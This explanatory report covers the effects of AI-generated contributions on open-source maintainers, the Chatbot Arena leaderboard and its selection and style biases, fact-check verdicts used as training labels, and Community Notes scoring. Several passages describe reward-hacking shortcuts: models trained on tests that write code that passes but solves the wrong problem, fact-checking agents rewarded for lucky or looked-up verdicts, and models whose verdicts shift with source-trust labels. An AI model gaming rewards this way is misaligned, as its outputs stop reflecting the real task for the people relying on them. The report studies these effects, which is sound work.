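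### How maintainers have responded to AI contributions

Running SWE-bench creates no work for the 12 projects, because the models fix old copies of the code and nobody submits the fixes. But open-source maintainers have had a difficult two years, mainly because people use AI tools to send them code and bug reports. GitHub said in a post quoted by Chiang that contributions now take less effort to create but no less effort to review.

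curl is the clearest case. From April 2019 it ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. The program confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports proved genuine, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the team had to read over twenty reports to find one real flaw instead of fewer than seven. Many of the bad reports were AI "slop", plausible text about flaws that didn't exist.

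LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes how curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried to stop invented bug reports. He added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. He finally announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), effective January 31, to remove the financial reason to invent reports. He blames people more than AI, and his decision had nothing to do with AI training or grading.

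The bad reports then almost disappeared, but the work increased. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg dates the change to March, when curl went back to handling reports through HackerOne. By the time he wrote *ignore the slop*, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. People had used AI for every recent report, and most were accurate. The end of the bounty and better AI tools could both explain the improvement, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

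AI tools have clearly improved curl. Over eight to ten months, the team merged 200 to 300 fixes for problems that AI scanners had found. Meanwhile Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, his wife had become worried about his hours, and he was concerned about his colleagues.

tldraw, a drawing library, announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, explains that many of them looked good and passed all the tests, and that the team had even merged a few. But their authors often ignored the project's instructions or never came back to finish the paperwork. Some pull requests fixed bugs that didn't exist, and Ruiz, tldraw's founder, traced these to a script of his own. He would type a hasty note, and Claude would expand it into a professional-looking issue, sometimes about an imaginary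 bug. An outsider's AI agent would then "fix" the bug. Here too the cause was people using AI tools, including the maintainer himself. tldraw has kept the policy and prefers to have its own agents write the code, according to Latent Space's *PR not welcome*.

A month later, a joke proposal suggested that tldraw would hide its tests as well. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, first reported the plan as real and then corrected himself. Moving the tests out of public view would have slowed down tldraw's own developers. The joke was believable because an AI agent with a thorough set of tests can rebuild a library from scratch, which threatens companies that sell licenses to their code. This threat again comes from how people use AI, not from training or benchmarks.

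Other projects have restricted contributions without closing them off. Godot's 2026 contribution policy bars newcomers to the game engine from adding features without permission until they have more than three merged pull requests, and it prohibits autonomous AI agents. Reviewing contributions is Godot's biggest bottleneck. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) links the program's end to similar pressures. Since June, GitHub has let maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Chiang reports that by November 20, a site that tracks AI policies listed 221 large or important projects. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted them with conditions, such as disclosure or human review.

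The volume of unwanted pull requests is hard to measure. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted those that maintainers had labeled as slop. The number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of them. The later decline could mean that there was less slop, that GitHub's new limits were working, or that maintainers had stopped bothering to label it.

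At least one project saw a sharp rise after that peak. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to give every newcomer a careful review in return for their effort, and found it "deeply demotivating" when this became impossible.

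Some contributors may be trying to improve their CVs. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, points out that recruiters look at people's GitHub profiles, which display their contributions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with contributions as the measure that employers use to judge people.

Training could still have contributed indirectly. Developers reward models for passing tests, and both Ruiz and Lamb describe code that is formally correct but solves the wrong problem. One would expect such code from models trained this way, but also from people who submit code without understanding the project. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

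Some maintainers are happier with the results. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library. The early AI fixes de Icaza found in other people's copies of the code weren't worth merging, but over the past year the fixes have mostly come close to what the project needs. Users who would once only have reported a bug now often send a fix.

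## Selecting models for their rank on a voting leaderboard

Models could memorize the answers to SWE-bench Verified because its 500 tasks never changed. Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in May 2023, is harder to memorize because its visitors write the questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site ranks the models using the record of these votes, which people cast for free, partly to try out new models. Companies advertise a high rank when they launch a model, so they have good reason to pick the version that voters will like best.

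### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would penalize a model for meeting strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_j − β_i))

Askell and colleagues used the same formula to train reward models, but with scores for single answers instead of strengths for whole models. The site finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to ratings R on a scale like the one used in chess:

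P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A model rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 in 64% of decided votes (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64). A 20-point lead corresponds to only 53%, which few users would notice, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

The method can compare two models that have never been paired in a vote, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that a model's strength doesn't depend on what people ask.

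### Private tests and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the site violated these assumptions in ways that favored a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals.

The team combined records of about two million comparisons, which the site calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The public records leave out unreleased models, so the team looked for those with a script that entered 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the models who they were. For example, 73 responses from a model code-named "kronus" identified it as Meta's Llama. Such responses can be wrong, so the resulting counts are estimates.

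The team found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, plus 16 more on a separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, Amazon had 7, and academic laboratories had none. A company could see the scores of all its variants in private and release only the best variant, and the public never saw the other scores.

Large companies also received more of the site's data. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could get at most 20% of the data on request.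 Private variants also bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

These prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The site had also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Removal can distort ratings even if it affects every group equally, because a retired model keeps the rating it earned on older questions. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that was good at Russian but retired early would not have benefited from that growth. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Removing one model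 halfway through a shift from the first kind to the second changed the final ranking.

### Training on the site's data

To find out how useful the data is, the team fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

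| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

By the rating formula, a model that wins 23.5% of the time is about 205 points behind its opponent, and one that wins 49.9% of the time is level with it. The gain is large given that the team trained each model only once and tuned nothing, but the MMLU scores didn't improve.

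The site's operators object that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues reply in the paper that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's own. This correlation is reassuring for ordinary models, but it may be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena data, where extremal Goodhart would be a concern. MMLU is also a narrow check, because training a model to hold better conversations seldom teaches it new facts. A flat MMLU score therefore doesn't show that the model's conversations improved only for Arena users.

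### The best of 27

Publishing only the best of many private scores raises the published score even when the models are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models. Each score is the true rating plus a random error, because different people voted on each model. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard error of a score is 10 points, the company can expect its best score to be about 20 points too high.

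A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n, which gives 10 points at 1,200 votes and 6.3 at 3,000. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting the same small model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Chance could easily explain the difference, as the operators pointed out, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such differences.

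Real variants differ, since a developer might train one to be brief and another to be chatty. These differences make the best score higher but also less misleading. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error still has one of 10, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4, and the best of 27 is about 45 points above average. Under the formula for regressional Goodhart, 400/500 of that lead, or 36 points, is due to a real difference between the variants and the other 9 points to luck.

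The 36 points are real in the sense that new voters would also prefer this variant. Whether it is better at anything besides winning votes depends on why voters prefer it.

### The operators' reply

The operators, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. They said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. Singh and colleagues maintain that only some providers knew about this option. Cohere learned of it in late 2024, after complaining, and the researchers say it used private variants only for their experiments.

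The two sides disagree less about the size of the selection effect than they seem to. LMArena criticized a simulation that showed a gain of 100 points or more, because the result depended almost entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators add that the simulation confused real differences between variants with luck, and that a benchmark is meant to find the better variant. Their simulation of identical models gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 given by the rough formula above. So they don't really dispute that picking the highest of many scores inflates the result.

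The paper's main text now describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The simulated gain is about 50 points for 20 variants, although the paper's summary box still gives 100 points for ten. The paper also includes the margins of error that LMArena had said were missing. In the paper, an estimated 38.6% of the data goes to open models, counting both open-weight and fully open-source ones, which is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. Singh and colleagues presented the same four main findings at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

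LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in after the release. New votes do remove it, but only gradually if the old votes still count. If luck raised a model's score by 20 points over 1,200 votes in the private test, about 7.5 of those points would remain after 2,000 new votes.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by the operators' first reply, which stressed that they publish scores only for models that companies release. Under that policy, a company can still test several variants and release the one that scores best. Willison wanted each top score to have a footnote saying how many variants the company had tried and how the others had scored.

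### Llama 4 and what voters like

The problem became public in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4, a few weeks before the paper came out. The version that ranked near the top of the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have been clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of that version's battles for the public to inspect and added the downloadable version to the site.

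The number of private tests mattered less here than what Meta had optimized for. Meta had found a style that people preferred in short side-by-side comparisons, then released a different model. New votes can't correct a score that is high because voters like the model's style.

The operators had measured the influence of style in August 2024, about seven months earlier, while the project still belonged to LMSYS, a research group that began as a collaboration between universities. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

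P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ · z)))

Here z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters give to it. For length, z starts from (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so a 20-token difference counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The team rescaled each measure to make the weights comparable, and estimated the weights together with the models' strengths.

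Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If z is in standard deviations, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That equals a lead of about 43 rating points, more than twice the gain from luck in the best-of-27 example.

Correcting for style lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Scale AI later built a rival voting leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also found strong preferences for length and formatting, so the effect isn't limited to one website's visitors.

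LMSYS acknowledged that the correction has limits. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the formula may then take away deserved credit. The formula also covers only features that someone has thought to count, so developers can still gain from any others. By 2025 the operators had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so they added emoji and positive or negative tone to the formula. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) warns that cheerful answers might also be better for unrelated reasons.

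### New rules and a company

The operators have since changed many rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, and limited how many times a very common prompt can count. In September 2025 they started removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. That month they also began labeling models tested privately before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive.

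Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score before a model's official launch to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, the site removes the score until it can test the model again. This addresses the Llama 4 problem. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, let providers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that can shape a model's style) for public models. The current version no longer mentions this.

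But companies can still privately test several variants and see the results, and the policy sets no fixed limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. The site adopted neither recommendation, so readers still can't tell how many attempts a company made before it got a top model.

The university project became a company, now called Arena. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the second round. The company makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports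 that annualized revenue from these evaluations had reached $100 million by June.

Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks, and volunteers' votes are now part of what it sells. Its published rules don't let anyone pay for a better rank, but they let Arena decide how many model variants it has room to test, and its customers have an interest in that decision.

The leaderboard is still prominent. In November 2026 it added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Arena's *Product Changelog* says that its AutoEvals service has also ranked models since July 2026, using reward models built from millions of users' preferences. These graders are faster than people, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that developers who can test against a fixed reward model as often as they like may eventually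 raise its scores without pleasing more voters.

Another new leaderboard ranks models on how they behave in longer tasks. Its "steerability" score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and a model that got things right the first time earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to count every conversation turn it can judge.

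### Did the voters change too?

The votes have certainly changed, but people's tastes may not have. By Singh and colleagues' count, English made up over 80% of prompts in the site's early days and nearly 50% by the start of 2025. People also asked more questions about mathematics and code. These changes could raise or lower a model's rating even if every voter judged exactly as before.

In March 2026 Arena also began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted those votes toward the ratings. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder. Arena found that people favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model the person had just been talking to. It added both effects to the rating formula, as it had done with length. The second effect may mean that people get used to a company's style,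 or only that a model continues a conversation more smoothly when a related model began it.

Millions of people have spent years reading long, cheerful answers full of bullet points, and may have come to expect them or grown tired of them. Researchers can't tell which from the published ratings, because the models, questions and voters all changed over the same period. A better test would show today's voters pairs of answers from 2023, with the original prompts, and compare their choices with the original votes. Researchers would still need to find voters similar to the original ones. The 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 that LMArena released with *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* could serve as a later baseline.

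## Fact-check verdicts as training labels

A fact-checker's verdict records whether a journalist who investigated a claim found it true, whereas votes on Arena record which answers people like. The fact-checker also publishes an article that sets out the evidence. Both features make verdicts attractive as *gold labels*, the answers that developers treat as correct in training or grading.

### How an article becomes a label

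In June 2026 Donald Trump said in a speech that the typical 401(k), an American retirement account, had gained almost $30,000 in 13 months. The US site PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False". A reader can easily find the claim, the speaker and the rating on the page, but a program that has to extract them from hundreds of differently designed websites will make mistakes.

ClaimReview is a tagging system that dates from 2015. Fact-checkers use it to label each article with a short piece of code that gives the claim, the speaker, the date and the rating in a standard form. They had tagged more than 250,000 fact checks by mid-2025, according to Poynter (2025), a nonprofit journalism institute. The tags were meant to help people searching the web, because Google could use them to show the verdict in its results.

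The same tags also provide a large set of labels. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which counts the world's fact-checkers each year, most recently in Ryan's *2026 census* (2026), collects the tags in a free dataset called Fact-Check Insights. By June 2024 the dataset covered more than 240,000 claims, and some researchers who had downloaded it planned to use it to benchmark language models.

Researchers have built more specialized datasets too. LIAR (2017) pairs political statements with PolitiFact's ratings, MultiFC (2019) combines claims from many fact-checking sites, and AVeriTeC (2023) adds evidence from the web. Verdicts also serve as the correct answers in benchmarks. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle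 at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains that each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

ClaimReview leaves out the evidence and the reasoning, which take up most of a fact-checker's time. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, recovered some of the evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles. They assumed that a sentence with a link to a listed source probably states evidence, and found 49,718 such links. A language model then rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. Before testing whether this evidence helped models predict verdicts, the team deleted every sentence that stated the verdict so that models couldn't copy the answer. The evidence improved predictions by 10 to 20 points on a standard accuracy measure.

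Fact-checkers also tend to choose doubtful claims to check. In one training pool described below, 68% of the claims were false. A model trained on such a pool without correction for this imbalance can do fairly well by calling every claim false.

### Rewarding a matching verdict

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to check claims by searching the web. At each step the model can search, open a page, or stop and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. None of these quite matches PolitiFact's "Mostly False", so a developer who wanted to fit PolitiFact's ratings into this scheme would have to decide where that rating belongs.

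The team used the gold verdicts twice. They first collected worked examples from a larger model, with GPT-5.1 reviewing its steps, and kept only those that ended in the right verdict. Qwen3-8B learned to imitate these 4,361 examples. Reinforcement learning followed, on 7,483 claims that the model didn't yet get right every time. The reward for each attempt was

reward = (1 if the verdict matches, otherwise 0) + (up to 0.15 for efficient searching) + (0.05 for correct formatting)

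An attempt gets the efficiency bonus only if it makes more than three searches or page visits, so the model can't earn it by giving up early. The bonus halves for every two steps beyond the shortest successful attempt that qualifies. If that attempt takes five steps and the full bonus is 0.15, it gets 1.20. An attempt that reaches the right verdict in nine steps gets 1 + 0.15/4 + 0.05 = 1.09, and a wrong verdict after five steps gets 0.20.

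A lucky guess after two searches still gets a reward of 1.05, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence justifies the verdict. Even so, the trained model averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, the highest of the methods the team compared.

### Looking up the answer

The easiest way for a model to match a fact-checker's verdict is to find the fact-checker's article. This is sensible when a chatbot is answering a question about an old rumor. But a model that learned only this in training would be unable to assess a claim that nobody had checked yet.

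Wang and colleagues therefore block professional fact-checking sites, along with web addresses that look like those of fact checks. They also remove pages without a clear date and every page published after the claim, which should exclude most news stories that repeat the verdict. Removing undated pages probably also excludes some good evidence, since many official pages carry no date.

The blocks can't prevent contamination, since the model may have memorized a fact check during pretraining. They can also miss old rumors, because a newspaper may have reported an earlier debunking long before the dataset's version of the claim appeared.

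Models aren't always good at the shortcut of finding the published verdict, at least before they have trained on a reward for matching it. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models need curated evidence to check political claims reliably, even when they can search the web. But that reward would reinforce any attempt that found the published verdict, so a developer can't assume models will stay bad at finding it.

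### Following a source's reputation

A model can also judge a claim by who published the evidence instead of what the evidence says. Many fact-checking systems make this more likely by attaching a reliability label to each source. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) introduces TrustSwap, a test that measures this effect. The researchers took the labels partly from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, and partly from their own lists and rules.

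The model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a label such as HIGH or LOW. It then gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and decides whether it needs more evidence. TrustSwap runs the same claim again with HIGH and LOW swapped and everything else, including the source names, unchanged. Under the researchers' rule, labels may affect the confidence and the decision to search, but the verdict should depend only on the evidence.

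One claim was that ICE, the US immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. A trained model with 4 billion parameters classified the claim as supported, with a confidence of 0.95, when the evidence was labelled HIGH, but as having too little information when it was labelled LOW. In another example, changing the label on a single Facebook post from LOW to HIGH changed the model's verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times.

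The team then trained models with reinforcement learning on 311 claims, for only 25 steps. The reward covered the verdict, the formatting and the citing of evidence, and made no mention of trust. They counted a changed verdict, or flip, only if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results in the main setting were:

| | Before training | After training |
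|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Flips to or from "not enough information" | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Flips between "supports" and "refutes" | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers of "not enough information" | 16.0% | 26.0% |

The flip rate rose in all five training runs and in all five of the other combinations of dataset and prompt. Accuracy changed little, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training made little consistent difference.

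The model does not seem to have learned that low trust means false, even though every training claim with a LOW source was false. If it had, it should have switched more often between "supports" and "refutes", but those flips became rarer. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to say "not enough information" more often in general, so a worse label could more easily move it to that answer. The researchers may have encouraged this by rebalancing the training claims, which raised the share with that verdict from 14.5% to 30%.

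Whether the result is bad depends on what counts as an error. Su and colleagues accept that a system could reasonably decline to judge when all its sources are unreliable, particularly if a human fact-checker then takes over. By that standard, only outright reversals are errors, and training improved the 8-billion-parameter model. A stricter rule that also counts declining to judge as an error makes more sense if outsiders can influence the labels, because anyone who got a source's rating changed could then change verdicts without changing the evidence.

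Stating the rule in the prompt raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, though the prompt also advised the models to search further when they had only low-trust evidence. To reduce flips, the team trained on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. This cut the smaller model's flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main setting with no loss of accuracy, and the model's confidence still responded to the labels. The training clearly reduced flips in four of the six settings.

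In the larger model the rate fell from 15.0% to 14.7%, which could easily be chance, and reversals rose slightly. The larger model needed a learning rate four times smaller to train stably, so the remedy may not have had enough time to work. The researchers suggest longer training, data in which labels and verdicts aren't correlated, and systems that keep the labels out of the verdict.

### Google and Meta withdraw

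In June 2025 Google stopped using ClaimReview to show verdicts in its search results. Google called this a minor cleanup that affected very few results and didn't change rankings, and said it had seen no effect on traffic to the pages in its tests. Fact-checkers had no warning. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that people had seen fact checks in Google's results over 120 million times in six months in the European Union alone.

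Both accounts can be true. Even 120 million views may be a tiny share of all Google results, and someone who could read the verdict in the results had less reason to click on the article. The loss would then affect searchers more than the sites' traffic.

Ordinary search results can also mislead. *The Great Retreat*, a paper by the European fact-checkers' association EFCSN, reports Full Fact's finding that 10% to 15% of searches for its recent fact checks produced an extract suggesting the opposite conclusion. In one case, the organizer of a London rally had claimed that three million people attended, while the police estimated 110,000 to 150,000. Google's extract from Full Fact's correction used a passage about a different event and suggested that over a million had attended.

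Fact-checkers had tagged their articles for free, largely so that people would see them. They can keep tagging them because ClaimReview is an open standard. Bill Adair of the Duke Reporters' Lab urges them to, partly because he hopes AI search will use the tags. If they stop, datasets such as Fact-Check Insights will stop growing. Even before Google's change, the number of newly tagged articles had fallen from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to 38,000 in the same months of 2025.

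Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop paying professionals to check posts in the US cost fact-checkers far more money. Nearly 160 projects worldwide, about a third of those active, were in Meta's fact-checking program at the time. The program continues outside the US, but in September 2026 Meta began testing crowd-written notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that such notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

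### Money, staff and closures

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* draws on a survey of 141 organizations in 71 countries, carried out in February 2026. Only 22.6% called their finances sustainable, while 67.2% said they were vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. Several measures worsened within a year:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's program | 45.5% | 34.3% |
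| Average share of revenue from TikTok's program | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organizations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organizations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |

These figures may understate the damage, because organizations that have closed don't answer surveys. The Duke census counts closures directly. Ryan reports that more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 started, the first time closures had outnumbered openings three to one. The total fell about 6%, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026, which is still more than twice the number in 2016.

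Most of the explanations are financial or political. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime writer took a buyout. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, reduced media funding in many countries. Of the surveyed organizations, 29% reported government pressure or interference.

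Full Fact lost more than a third of its income when Google ended its support, worth over £1 million in 2024. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, reports that the charity cut 11 jobs, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably publishing fewer fact checks than a year earlier.

AI summaries may be adding to the pressure. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told its 2026 conference that "AI-generated summaries" and monopolistic platforms had undercut fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). The survey doesn't measure this effect. Although 62% of organizations said their audience grew in 2025, visits to their websites could have fallen while more people watched their short videos.

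Neither the survey nor the census attributes any closure to AI training. Fact-checkers could mainly lose out on fees for their work, since copying a published verdict doesn't take away a reader or a grant. Very few have ever received such a fee. Only 2.9% of the surveyed organizations, about four of the 137 that answered, had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. With so few agreements, the drop may mean little. Nearly two-thirds let AI companies' crawlers copy their sites, 14.6% blocked them, and the rest weren't sure.

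The decline still matters to anyone who trains on verdicts, because there will be fewer new ones and they will cover fewer topics. The share of organizations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year. More than half of the organizations have built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation. If a fact-checker misses a tool's mistake, the mistake can end up in a gold label and then in another model's training data.

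### Fact-checkers as graders

Some fact-checkers now grade AI systems themselves. Full Fact received £400,000 from an American foundation for the first year of a chatbot benchmark. In a similar trial earlier in 2026, chatbots made dozens of major errors in assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Full Fact tested the models through developer interfaces, so people using the companies' apps may get different answers.

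For the new benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

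In an August 2026 test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries above search results did worse.

This kind of grading captures much of what a verdict label leaves out, because a person reads the whole answer and can mark it down for a missing caveat. It is also slow, which is one reason the benchmark has only 22 questions so far. Full Fact publishes the questions with its own model answers, so anyone can check its marking. But a developer could use them to fix only those 22 answers, and Full Fact would then need new questions to find out whether the chatbot had improved more generally.

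## Community Notes ratings as a training signal

Full Fact's staff marked chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand. Community Notes is a much larger source of human judgment, with 212.9 million ratings in its public records by mid-June 2026, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). But each rating shows only whether one person found a note helpful, and people may like a note just because it embarrasses the other side. X therefore uses an algorithm that tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its raters' politics.

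### How the algorithm scores a note

The program, originally called Birdwatch, at first showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. A large enough group of like-minded people could push a note over that line. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that Twitter, as X was then called, developed to replace this rule. It predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

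predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is people's general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's own score is i_n, the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain.

The algorithm uses a technique called matrix factorization to estimate all these numbers from the ratings alone, without any data on the raters' politics. It places people who rate the same notes the same way close together on the line. In practice, the line corresponds closely to left and right, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

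The algorithm looks for the numbers that minimize the sum of

(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two parts are penalties that keep the numbers small. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose that μ + i_u is 0.4 for everyone, and that every rater is at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint line. Twenty people at +1 all rate a note helpful. Together, i_n and f_n have to account for the remaining 0.6. The penalty is smallest when f_n is five times as large as i_n, so i_n comes out at about 0.10. Now suppose that ten people at +1 and ten at −1 all rate another note helpful. Any f_n that raised the predicted rating for one group would lower it for the other, so i_n has to account for the 0.6 and is about 0.60. A note needs an i_n of 0.40 for Helpful status,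 so X would show only the second note, although all twenty ratings of each note were "helpful".

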